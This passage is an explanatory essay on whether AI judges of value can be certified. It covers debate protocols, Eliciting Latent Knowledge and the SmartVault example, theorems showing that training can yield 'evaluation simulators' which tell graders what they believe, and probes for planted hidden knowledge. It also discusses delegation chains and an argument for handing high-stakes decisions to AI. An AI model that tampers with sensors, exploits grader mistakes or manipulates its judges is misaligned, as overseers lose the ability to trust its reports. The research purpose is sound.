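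Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses points if she does not. Suppose her answer is right only if five claims are all true, but one of them is false and neither system can tell which. Bob gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, and gives no chance that all five are. If Alice says that 80% is too low for some claim, she gains 0.2 when the claim is true and loses 0.8 when it is false. On average she gets

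0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

Hiding the mistake gains her nothing, and she also misses a separate reward at the start, which depends on Bob's estimate agreeing with her answer.

An honest Alice must also be able to win against a dishonest Bob. In the rounds before the last, the rules compare the probability Bob gave a claim with the one implied by his probabilities for its parts. If he starts with a lie, he must eventually either contradict himself or disagree with the person who judges the last claim. The rewards grow each round, so Alice then earns more than she lost earlier.

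The proof assumes that an honest Alice can answer every claim that might come up. It also assumes that Bob has access to the same abilities as Alice and somewhat more computing power, and the amount in the proof grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim in a split. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him requires the right answers at every step, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training found a similar strategy.

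The most restrictive assumption is that Alice's argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only limited doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in the original definition of this condition.

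For example, suppose people accept that a drug works if most studies support that conclusion, and two-thirds of them do. Then ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, even if the studies tend to go wrong together. A chain of 20 steps that must all be true is much more fragile. Even if each step has only a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be certain to be false, because there might always be exactly one bad step.

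Bob can defeat Alice when she can find only unstable arguments for a true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method provides no way to distinguish such arguments from false ones. So if Alice loses a debate about the housing law, officials should not conclude that her answer was false.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since simplified the method. Alice says which of her smaller claims are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose one of the claims at random for further debate.

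Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers on a question support her. If no more than half do, she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts on her side. Bob can therefore pick one of those at random, knowing nothing about the papers, and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Instead, he can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

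Over several levels, this greatly reduces the checking needed. Suppose each claim rests on 99 others and the debate goes three levels down, so there are 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom. If Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of following the error at each level, he has at least a one-in-64 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom, and 300 separate runs would catch Alice about 99% of the time.

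The guarantees are also stronger than those of the 2025 method. They apply to each question rather than on average over many, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the 2025 method may require Bob to adapt to Alice's particular strategy.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better on such problems if it can only ask people for verdicts and doesn't know how they reach them. If 200 out of 300 districts had lower rents under the new housing law, Alice could make a stable argument that rents fell in most districts. But an argument that the law changed wages, which changed where people had children, which changed the country by 2060, might fail at any step. Better debate rules would not fix this problem unless researchers found some other way to use human judgement.

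*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies methods that replace the two debaters with a single system, which proves its answer to a checker. According to Li and colleagues, these methods require either a calculation that still works when a small share of the human judgements are wrong, or human judgements with a special algebraic structure. They also require someone to set out the whole calculation in advance, which would be very hard for thirty years of a country's history.

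### When people agree on the facts

Suppose Alice and Bob agree that, as before, the housing law saves tenants $6 billion a year in all and costs owners $10 billion. If a dollar to a tenant counts w times as much as a dollar to an owner, the law does more good than harm when

6w > 10, or w > 1.67.

A debate can establish this threshold because every step is arithmetic or a matter of record. The judge would also see exactly what remains to be decided. Forethought makes the related point that AI advice in general could teach people the factual reasons behind their moral disagreements, which would help them choose which of their intuitions to trust.

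The debaters can then argue about w. Alice might point out that the judge supports a welfare programme that makes sense only if a dollar to a poor household counts at least double. Bob might reply that many of the owners are poor pensioners. Both arguments appeal to things the judge already accepts, and they could expose an inconsistency in the judge's views. But even after an honest debate, a consistent judge will reject the law if they count every dollar equally and approve it if they count tenants' dollars double.

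The proofs don't help choose between these two judges, because in them the right answer to each of the smallest questions is by definition whatever the human judge says. This is harmless when the question is what a zoning map shows, but if it is how much a tenant's loss should count, the proofs guarantee at most that the verdict follows from the judge's own values.

Irving and colleagues also note that a debate follows one line of argument, while many judgements combine several. To handle this, one debater can summarise all the considerations and the other can challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition, as the dollars do here, but they are unsure whether it works in general. The loss of a neighbourhood where people have known each other for forty years, for example, may not be an amount that can be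 subtracted from the savings on rent.

For such cases they would let a debater argue that the question has no confident answer. In the holiday example, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets or makes hard to compare. A debater could also argue that nobody can say whether the housing law was good overall. The judge would have to reward this argument only when it was justified, because otherwise every debate about values could end without an answer.

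## The case that good test results cannot certify a judge beyond its checkers

Debate and the ladder of evaluators both train systems on verdicts that people reach, with or without help. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, argues that even if debate worked as well as its supporters hope, training could still produce an evaluation simulator, a system that would pass every test an honest one would pass.

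### The diamond in the vault

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors, locks and other devices that its owners cannot operate it themselves, so an AI system does it for them. The owners watch the room through a camera. The system chooses what to do in three steps:

1. A model called the predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show.
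2. A second model, trained on people's ratings of such footage, rates the prediction.
3. The system compares many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage gets a high rating.

One sequence of actions might lock the doors before a robber gets in. Another might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so it keeps showing a diamond. The footage looks equally good in all three cases, and if the actions are complicated enough, the owners cannot tell what happened.

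The predictor must represent the difference somewhere, or it could not predict what the camera would show after the tampering. To let the owners use that information, developers add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer. For example, they let a weak AI system run the vault, because its attempts at tampering are obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly when a stronger system is in charge.

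The housing law could raise the same problem. Suppose an AI system looks for ways of administering the law that will lower the rents in the official register. Some would lead builders to put up more apartments, but others would lead landlords to move part of the rent into fees that the register leaves out. A good predictor would have to represent those fees to forecast the register correctly, but officials who read the forecast would see only falling rents.

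### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports that it is in the robber's bag. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that conclusion.

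Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

| What happens | What people see | Direct translator | Human simulator | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doors keep the robber out | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| The robber hangs a crude photograph in front of the camera | An obvious fake | No | No | Yes |
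| The robber tampers with the camera flawlessly | A diamond | No | Yes | No |

More tests of the same kind would not help to tell them apart. By Bayes' rule,

P(translator | results) / P(simulator | results) = [P(translator) / P(simulator)] × [P(results | translator) / P(results | simulator)].

Both reporters would answer every checkable question correctly, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. A developer who thought the two equally likely before testing should still think so after 10,000 correct answers.

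If the people who supply the labels make mistakes, the wrong reporter scores higher on the tests. For example, if the footage misleads them in 5 of 1,000 cases, the direct translator scores 995, while the human simulator copies their mistakes and scores 1,000.

### More sensors and better labels

The owners could install more cameras, including cameras that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible, since it makes tampering harder. But it would not help the owners tell the two reporters apart, because the human simulator would predict what a person watching all the cameras would conclude. The owners would also have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own system.

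Better labels help more. Christiano and colleagues test them in a game where a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a case in which it would fail.

The builder might have one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one that an observer overlooks. The observer will conclude that nobody tampered with the camera, and a reporter that imitates this observer will get the answer wrong and lose marks. The breaker replies that training could instead produce a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, one who checks all 100. That reporter would get full marks and fail only when the system used a weakness that no person could have thought of, such as an unknown quirk of transistors.

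The builder might then use AI assistants, kept honest by debate or a similar method, to teach people about transistors, so that they understand more attacks and can label them correctly. The breaker answers that training may discover facts more easily than anyone can explain them. For example, it might be much easier to train a model that predicts how proteins fold than one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If so, a predictor would still use facts that people and their assistants did not know, and a reporter could imitate the best-informed person and still leave those facts out.

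Finally, people could adopt whatever way of thinking best predicts the footage. But the best model of the vault might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People would then predict the footage well but be unable to say whether the diamond was there. Similarly, a physicist in 1880 who came across special relativity would have had trouble finding the aether in it.

Each improvement lets people label more cases correctly, but some cases may still be beyond them. How much this matters depends on how likely those cases are, and the game does not measure that. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any coherent case in which it fails, however improbable, because they want methods that would still work on systems far more capable than today's. They also say that the most natural way for a reporter to answer may be to translate its own understanding into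 human language.

### What the theorems prove

In June 2026 this argument received a mathematical treatment from Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects and whose nodes stand for facts, decisions and rewards. In one example, developers train a system to say whether pieces of computer code are correct, and an engineer grades its answers. The main variables are:

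- Y, whether the code really is correct
- D, the system's answer
- E, what the engineer believes
- U, the reward, which is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise.

Y can affect the reward only through E, because developers cannot give feedback on facts they do not observe.

An answer D is truthful if it equals the true value Y, and honest if it is the value of Y that the system considers most probable. For example, a football referee may rely on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If he follows a linesman who is mistaken, his decision is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest and truthful answers are the same for a system that is capable enough and has enough information to settle the question. Developers can therefore reward honest answers by rewarding true ones wherever people can recognise the truth.

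Two more theorems describe what happens when people cannot always recognise it. Both concern robustly capable systems, meaning systems that find the highest-scoring way to answer in every situation they are meant to handle.

**If the engineer makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator.** A mistake is learnable if the system's best guess about the engineer's verdict differs from its best guess about whether the code is correct. Suppose the engineer approves 80% of programs that contain a certain time-zone error. When the system recognises the error, answering "correct" scores 0.8 on average and answering "incorrect" scores 0.2, so the system does best by giving an answer it believes to be false. If she approved only 40% of these programs, with no pattern to which ones, answering "incorrect" would score 0.6, and the system would still do best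 by answering honestly.

This result follows almost directly from rewarding agreement with the engineer. It still applies to much real training, because people often make systematic mistakes, as they do on the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

**If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.** Suppose she grades 5,000 short programs perfectly but would miss a subtle fault deliberately hidden in a longer one. Her evaluations match the truth throughout training (E = Y), so a system that aims to say what is true and a system that aims to say what she would think both get full marks. On the longer program, the first answers "incorrect" and the second answers "correct". If the training method doesn't favor one robustly capable system over another, it could produce either.

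The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The system and the developers think about the world in terms of the same variables, and every question clearly refers to one of them.
- The system makes no mistakes about what it directly observes.
- It answers with a single best guess instead of a probability.
- For the theorem about learnable mistakes, the answer affects the reward but does not change the facts on which the reward depends.
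- For the theorem about perfect feedback, the training method is indifferent: as far as the developers know, it could produce any of the robustly capable systems.

The housing question violates some of these assumptions. A verdict in 2040 that the law was harming the country might lead parliament to repeal it, which would change the facts about 2060. Also, not everyone understands the variable "better off" in the same way. Friedl and colleagues accept that it is hard even to define an honest answer when the system and the people asking have different concepts. Dropping their assumption that the system and the people share the same variables would probably make the problem harder for developers.

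The theorem about perfect feedback does, however, depend entirely on indifference, so it would not apply to training methods that favoured honest systems. It also does not give a probability that training will go wrong. A method that produced an honest system 999 times out of 1,000 would still not guarantee one. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its result, which is that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty.

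### What this means for a judge with a good record

Under Shulman's plan, a judge's record would include forecasts. These seem to avoid the problem, because the outcome shows who was right without an engineer having to decide.

Tests can sometimes expose a system that only imitates its checkers' beliefs. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. A system that imitated the astronomers' beliefs of 1845 would have lost marks a year later, because Galle corrected the planet's calculated position by one degree. Shulman's test of forecasting modern physics from the knowledge of 1900 would likewise expose a system that imitated the physicists of 1900.

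But neither test would detect a system that predicts what people will eventually record instead of what is true. If forecasts are graded against a rent register, training could produce a judge that predicts the register's entries. This judge would score the same as an honest one that predicts what tenants pay, until landlords began moving rent into fees that the register omits. After that, it would score higher than the honest one.

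Rewarding honesty more cleverly does not solve this either. Statisticians have designed scoring rules under which forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they believe. For instance, someone who thinks an event 70% likely and states a probability r can expect a penalty under the Brier score of

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r²,

which is smallest at r = 0.7. The rule works only if somebody later observes whether the event happened. Friedl and colleagues point out a further difference. The rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest while the payments continue, but developers want a system that stays honest after training, when nobody is scoring its answers.

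### Whether training would favour honesty

Real training methods probably favor some systems over others that score equally well. They may tend to produce simpler or faster ones, and developers can add penalties to steer training toward the kind they want. Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would be larger for the human simulator.

Penalising complexity might favour the direct translator over the human simulator, but perhaps not when the predictor is large. The direct translator needs only something like a dictionary, whereas the human simulator needs a working model of how people reason. As the predictor grows, the dictionary may grow too, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor represents a room as a collection of atoms, the dictionary could need a very long entry to say how many people are in the room.

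Another proposal is to penalise computing time. The predictor has already worked out what happened to the diamond, so the translator can look up the result, while the human simulator has to reason through the footage as a person would. This gives the translator an advantage if the training questions require a lot of human reasoning, but not if they are easy. Christiano and colleagues find this more promising than their other ideas, since someone might be able to design questions hard enough that answering honestly takes less computing time than simulating a human.

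Developers could also penalise a reporter for relying on what the predictor computes last. The honest reporter can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has determined that the robber will take the diamond, while the human simulator usually has to wait for the finished footage. But a careful robber might tamper with the camera first and steal the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. The predictor would then compute what people will believe before it computes whether there will be a theft, so the human simulator could answer sooner than the honest reporter.

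A fourth check is to compare answers across similar cases. Suppose two scenes are almost identical, but the tampering is obvious in one and well hidden in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably reporting what people would have concluded anyway. This check could catch a reporter that treats every case separately, but one that learned to keep its answers consistent across cases might still pass.

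None of these penalties settles the matter, but several use information about how a reporter arrives at its answers, which the impossibility theorems leave out. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest training systems with feedback from interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside a model.

### Reading a model's internal workings

A common interpretability method is to train a probe, a small program that uses the numbers inside a model to predict whether a statement the model is processing is true. If a model approved faulty code but internally represented it as faulty, a probe might reveal this.

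A probe can fail in the same way as a reporter. People label its training data, so the pattern it finds may represent what people would believe instead of what is true. To test for this, researchers need a model that hides something they already know it knows. For example, they could train a model to approve faulty code for one user but judge the same code correctly for everyone else. Then they could train a probe on the other users' requests and test it on the first user's.

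Suppose the model rejects 95% of faulty programs from other users but only 10% from that user, and the probe flags 80% of the faulty programs from that user. The probe has then closed

(80 − 10) / (95 − 10) ≈ 82%

of the gap between what the model reports and what it can tell.

Researchers have built test cases and tools for this kind of work. Friedl and colleagues cite the "quirky" language models of Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, which contain hidden knowledge for elicitation methods to find. They also cite benchmarks by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) for detecting measurement tampering, which put the SmartVault problem in a form that researchers can score. Since then, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) have trained language models, called activation oracles, to explain the internal activity of other models. In principle, researchers could ask an activation oracle about many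 subjects, whereas they usually train a probe for one.

If a method succeeded on planted knowledge, that would be real evidence that it finds more than what people would believe. The evidence would be stronger if the method also worked on programs harder than those it was trained on. But researchers can score the result only because they know which programs are faulty. When no engineer can recognise a fault, nobody can confirm that the probe has found the model's knowledge of it. It is also somewhat unclear what the probe is looking for, because Friedl and colleagues note that AI systems may not have beliefs in a form that people can interpret.

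These methods could still be useful without certifying anything. If a judge reports that the housing law lowered rents and a probe suggests that the judge represents this as false, officials have a reason to investigate and may discover the fees.

### When nobody knows how to grade the answers

Each example so far involves a fact that somebody could discover. The owners can open the vault and test the stone, and the faulty program will eventually fail. Much of philosophy has no such test. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, thinks AI systems may therefore become very good at science while remaining poor at philosophy. Forethought interviewed him in 2026 about whether this lag is inevitable.

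Dai makes the case in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) by comparing AI doing philosophy with AI drawing hands. At the time, image generators drew convincing people whose hands had four or six fingers. Good pictures of hands were a small part of the training data, and hands can take many positions. Dai did not expect the problem to last, because anyone can recognise a bad hand, developers can photograph as many good ones as they need, and people understand anatomy well enough to write software to correct the mistakes.

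Philosophy has the same difficulties, since good examples are scarce and much of what is called philosophy is unhelpful. But it has none of the remedies, because nobody can quickly produce large amounts of good new philosophy or write down the principles that make it good, and it is hard to tell whether a system is improving. This casts doubt on Bentham's Bulldog's hope that philosophical ability will come with general reasoning ability. Even if it did, people might not be able to tell that the system had become better at philosophy.

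In the discussion below the essay, Dai adds that partial progress could be dangerous. At the time, almost nobody trusted AI systems to do philosophy. If they came to seem much better at it without being so, many people would start to trust them and would be hard to persuade to stop.

One reader there raises the problem of choosing the graders. Analytic philosophers, who favour explicit argument, and phenomenologists, who study the structure of experience, often dismiss each other's work as not philosophy. Each side would mark down a system the other admired. Dai replies that he would first try to understand what both groups are doing when they philosophise. If there is no time for that before AI systems become very powerful, he supposes developers will have to rely on their own taste.

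Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* gives a more hopeful account of the same difficulty. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, but the views are his own. He uses "human-like philosophy" to mean the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He avoids calling it "correct" because he thinks some questions, especially in ethics, may have no objectively correct answer. People might still care a great deal that AI systems extend human ideas in a human way, for instance when deciding whether experiments on pigs are acceptable.

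He distinguishes the ability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects AI systems to gain the ability eventually, because a system that is better than people at everything will also be better at predicting how they would extend their own ideas. He worries more about the disposition, because a system might know exactly what people would conclude on reflection and still reason in some other way.

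Manipulation is his main example. Suppose a judge of the housing law can foresee that officials will keep the law if the judge first describes the young families who found homes, and repeal it if the judge first describes the pensioners whose houses lost value. The judge can't settle which order is fair just by asking the officials, because their answer may depend on how it words the question. It needs an idea of fair persuasion that extends well beyond the cases people have thought about, and it has to apply that idea as they would want.

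Carlsmith agrees with Dai that philosophy is unusually hard to grade. Researchers who want to evaluate long-range forecasts can at least practise on shorter or older ones. In ethics they can observe which opinions become popular, but that does not tell them whether those opinions are right. He nevertheless thinks developers can make progress with methods they would use anyway. They could:

- train systems on examples of excellent philosophical reasoning, particularly by people facing a real decision
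- have the best human philosophers grade the systems' work, and use scalable oversight to extend their reach
- study how systems change their views when given time to reflect
- inspect the reasoning inside a system as well as its conclusions
- get help with all of this from AI systems.

He also doesn't think that people must settle the deepest questions first. People need little philosophy to see that a system should not kill people or copy itself to outside computers. Developers could begin with systems that reliably avoid these actions and use them to work on the subtler problems. He makes an exception for manipulation, because people will be exposed to it as soon as they start working with these systems.

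In a January 2026 comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai argued that human feedback is slow and expensive, has no firm basis, and is unlikely to stay reliable when a much more capable system is optimising for it. He called the published results of scalable oversight underwhelming. He also observed that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because philosophers contradict one another. Developers would have to either impose one tradition on everyone or reproduce the whole range of disagreement, and he finds neither acceptable.

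If two philosophers approve incompatible answers to a question that has a right answer, at least one of them is mistaken, so the theorem about learnable mistakes is relevant. A system that could tell which tradition its grader belonged to could learn to predict the grader's mistake, and would be rewarded more for repeating it than for correcting it.

If the question has no right answer, the theorem does not apply, but Carlsmith's standard still does. An evaluation simulator would meet that standard only where graders' present opinions match those they would hold after reflection. Suppose today's philosophers would count a dollar to a tenant as worth 1.5 dollars to an owner, but would say 2 after ten more years of thought. The threshold worked out earlier was 1.67, so the housing law fails at 1.5 and passes at 2. A simulator would say the law fails, because today's philosophers would give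 that verdict the highest grade, and they could not know that they would later change their minds.

Carlsmith's plan depends on having time to use safe but philosophically limited systems to build better ones. Dai fears that by the time AI systems surpass people in most fields but lag in philosophy, it will be too late to stop. He later added to his comment that one narrow way out would be for the systems themselves to recognise how bad they are at philosophy and understand why that is a reason to pause. He expects them to lack that understanding by default too, though he thinks it may be somewhat easier to give them than philosophical skill.

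## The case for leaving judgements of value to people

If nobody can certify an AI judge on questions of value, people could ask it only about facts. The judge would report, for example, what happened to rents and commuting times, and people would decide whether the country was better off. Some researchers favour this division because plain questions of fact may be the only ones people can get an AI system to answer honestly. Another argument is that people could never have good grounds for treating an AI system as an authority on values, however wise it seemed.

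Christiano and colleagues make the practical argument in appendices to the report that introduced the SmartVault, the imaginary building that protects a diamond.

### Asking only plain questions of fact

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" aims for "narrow elicitation", which means getting honest answers to questions that people already understand and whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew what was going on. Examples are "Is the diamond in the vault?" and "Is this family safe?"

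Narrow elicitation has to reveal why things look the way they do. Suppose an AI system predicts that a camera will show a family eating dinner in 2035. The ordinary explanation is that the family is there and the camera works. But the camera might be pointing at a recording, the diners might be actors pretending to be happy, or tiny machines might be controlling their brains. In those cases the picture looks normal only because someone worked hard to make it look that way. The system has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from all the others, but it doesn't have to explain how the deception works, which may involve technology that nobody yet understands.

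Some factual questions are too vague to have a clear answer. For example, it may be unclear whether a strawberry that an AI system built from scratch is really a strawberry. People can instead ask whether the strawberry grew on a plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another, and so on back to a time before AI systems had interfered with anything.

Other questions rest on a mistaken idea. Suppose people think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party. A system that knows about viruses could reasonably tell them that there was miasma at the party, because a virus caused the pattern of illness they attribute to miasma. If a terrorist had poisoned the guests instead, that answer would be wrong.

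Christiano and colleagues think the question "How good is this future?" is far beyond what narrow elicitation can answer. To judge a distant future, people would need facts that the system could not explain to them and concepts they do not have. For example, they might have to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally.

Narrow answers may still be enough to keep people safe, and people who are safe can work out the harder questions later. Christiano and colleagues also argue that if the world is going well, it should be obvious whether people are alive and healthy, so something has already gone wrong if that is a borderline question.

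Even plain questions may be less safe than they look. According to *Is ELK enough?* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), some reasonable designs could answer "yes" when asked whether a diamond is in a vault, regardless of where the diamond really was. This could happen even with an honest reporter that translated the system's knowledge directly, and even if the plan contained all the information needed to find the diamond.

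### Choosing who will judge

An AI system still needs some way to choose between actions whose effects last for decades. Christiano and colleagues propose that people choose whose judgement to trust. A person today considers the people who might exist tomorrow, depending on what the system does, and picks the one she would most like to decide for her, usually herself one day older. That person picks the next delegate, and after many such steps the last delegate judges the far future. Before acting, the system works through the whole chain by predicting what each person would say.

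Suppose that in 2030 an official called Maria must either pass the housing law everywhere (Plan A) or try it in 50 districts first (Plan B). To keep the example short, each step covers a year and there are only three:

1. Maria asks what her life will be like in 2031. Under Plan A she is safe, but protests over evictions leave her no time to think. Under Plan B she is safe and can study the first results. She picks the Maria of 2031 under Plan B.
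2. The system predicts whom that Maria would choose for 2032. She could choose herself again, but she prefers her colleague Tomas, who will have spent a year talking to tenants and owners. She asks whether anyone has threatened or bribed him, and the answer is no.
3. The system predicts whom Tomas would choose for 2033. He picks Leila, a researcher who by then has found a way to describe what the new streets do to friendships between neighbours.

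The system then predicts which plan Leila would prefer if she knew what the country would be like in 2060 under each. If she would prefer Plan A, the system recommends it in 2030, even though this Leila would exist only under Plan B. Maria never has to judge the country of 2060 or understand Leila's idea.

Leila judges a world she does not live in because, if the last delegates judged only their own world, a system could do well by making them easy to please.

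The proposal depends on four assumptions, besides honest answers to narrow questions:

- It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while AI systems gather resources and keep options open for them.
- People accept a future in which AI systems look after basic needs and mostly wait for later generations to work out what is good.
- AI systems can reason about what people want, and what future people will say, at least as well as the report does.
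- The people in the chain are reasonable and can reason about their situation equally well.

The second assumption is partly a judgement of value. Someone who thinks there is an emergency, such as the suffering of billions of animals, might not accept a long wait.

### Judging each year from the year before

The chain relies on foresight-based evaluation, in which people judge the predicted results of an action before the system takes it. Judging afterwards would reward a system for changing what people want. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advert by a brilliant marketer that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote her life to making paperclips. She is then glad she saw the advert, but she would have refused to watch it if someone had described the result to her beforehand.

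A predicted future is harder to judge when it is unfamiliar. People in 2030 who saw an accurate prediction of life in 2060 might not understand the technology or customs. They would be tempted to judge that future by whether its inhabitants said they were happy, but an AI system might have manipulated the inhabitants into saying so.

In a later discussion, one of the report's authors suggested judging the future one year at a time. A person in 2029 would judge whether 2030 looks good, and people could trust her judgement because a person in 2028 had already judged that 2029 looked good. Each person would judge only the following year, when the world would still be much like their own.

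This works only if not too much changes in a year. If AI systems compressed a century of new technology into 2029, a person at the start of that year might understand 2030 no better than someone in 1930 would have. The author replies that people need not keep up with their AI systems and can change slowly while the systems protect them. This again assumes that protecting them is easy.

### What could go wrong along the chain

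Small mistakes could add up, as they could on the ladder of evaluators. Suppose each delegate has a 1% chance of picking someone with worse judgement, and no later delegate notices. Over 30 yearly steps, the chance of at least one such mistake is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

Christiano and colleagues describe one-day steps, which make each choice easier but require nearly 11,000 choices over 30 years. For the total risk to stay at 26%, each delegate could have only about a one in 36,000 chance of making such a mistake.

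They reply that people already live this way. Everyone makes choices each day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and hopes that their later selves will reach good conclusions. They add that with AI systems protecting them, people could be just as cautious as before. This is a fair point, but ordinary human growth has sometimes gone very badly, so a process that is no riskier could still be very risky.

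Manipulation is harder to notice than a missed meal. Narrow elicitation treats whatever people do not understand as noise, so it cannot distinguish a chance influence from a clever plan. Christiano and colleagues would therefore compare many versions of the future that look equally good in advance. Suppose Maria might see any of 1,000 adverts and does not care which. After 999 of them, she would give a world full of paperclips 2 points out of 100. After the marketer's advert, she would give it 100. Her average rating is

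(999 × 2 + 100) / 1,000 ≈ 2.1,

so the system should not fill the world with paperclips, even if the marketer's advert is the one she actually sees.

Averages can also mislead. Most mixtures of gases would slowly damage the minds of people who breathed them, so a system that averaged over all possible atmospheres might conclude that people reason properly only when their minds are damaged. Christiano and colleagues would correct for this by favouring conditions like those humans are adapted to, but the system would then need to recognise which new conditions are dangerous. They describe the whole approach as a current best guess.

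The system must also predict everyone in the chain. Christiano and colleagues think it only has to know that future people will want to be safe and to have resources, which the system can use once those people have decided what they want. They do not expect it to predict people's distant opinions in any detail. They argue that this task is no harder than the planning a power-seeking system would have to do for future copies of itself.

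In Maria's case that would not be enough. If the choice between the plans depends on Leila's new idea, the system has to predict that idea to know which plan she would prefer. If it can't, Plan B is the safest course, because a trial is easier to reverse. The chain seems more useful for getting a system to keep options open than for judging whether the housing law was good.

Delegates may also have a reason to hide mistakes. Suppose Leila realises that Maria made a serious error in 2031. If Leila reports it, the system may choose a different course in 2030, and the life she knows will never happen. The author who suggested yearly steps admits that it is not clear how to handle this.

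### Whether anyone could know that a judge has better values

Christiano and colleagues would let people in the chain choose a machine as their delegate. In *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, an essay published by RadicalxChange, Prewitt (2024) argues that nobody could ever be confident that the machine was the better judge of values, even if everyone said it was.

Prewitt starts by accepting that people make mistakes about values. They may like bad art or make wrong moral judgements. An AI system could therefore judge better than people without being perfect. But to find out whether it did, someone would have to grade its answers. Ordinary users cannot settle the matter, because they make these mistakes themselves. Philosophers make mistakes too, so if they graded the answers or the system were trained on their work, someone would still have to check their judgements. Universal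 agreement with the system would not show that it was right either, because one of the main dangers is a system that could mislead nearly everyone.

Prewitt argues that an objective test does not avoid this, because whoever chooses the test has already taken a view about what goodness is. The objection would apply, for instance, to officials who scored a housing law by how closely its results match those that people usually call good. The officials could appeal to an authority instead, but accepting its rulings would not tell them whether those rulings are right.

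He also thinks such tests could appear to show progress where there was none. Suppose a system correctly predicts 70% of people's answers to moral questions. If half the population then starts copying its answers, its score rises to

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% = 85%,

although the system has not changed. The higher score might persuade still more people to copy it.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had a language model give moral advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Participants found the advice no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. This gives some support to Prewitt's worry, because people who follow advice without being moved by the reasons for it may not notice when it gets worse.

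Prewitt would let people use AI systems to explore a difficult choice, such as how to help a friend in distress, but not to decide the parts that observation cannot settle. Keeping a human in charge would not be enough if that person had already left the important thinking to a machine. He hopes people will come to find such deference distasteful.

Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* makes a related objection that would apply even to a judge that was always right. Philosophers such as Adam Smith, Immanuel Kant and John Rawls asked people to imagine a standpoint beyond their own, and in their accounts the person making the choice does the imagining. An official who adopts an AI judge's view of how much tenants should count skips that step.

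Prewitt's argument gives more reason to distrust AI systems than to trust people. If every test of values begs the question, no test can show that people judge better than machines, so he needs some other reason to leave the decision to people. Societies accept some authorities without believing they are always right, as when they accept the president voters chose. But that is a claim about who is entitled to decide, and Prewitt leaves most of the politics for another essay.

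### The case for handing decisions to reflective AI systems

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues instead that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and that these systems should think carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good reasons to.

There are three reasons to hand decisions to AI systems at all. Developers can aim directly at making these systems more virtuous than people. The systems will also be far more intelligent than people, and they will be able to decide faster when technology is changing too quickly for human committees.

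The case for reflective systems in particular rests on how often people have been wrong. Bentham's Bulldog quotes Evan Williams, who doubts that many past societies, if any, avoided systematic discrimination, unnecessary wars and routine torture. It would be suspicious if the present generation were the first to make no terrible moral mistakes. One possible mistake is ignoring the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never thought about. Another would be mistreating digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers), which might one day vastly outnumber humans.

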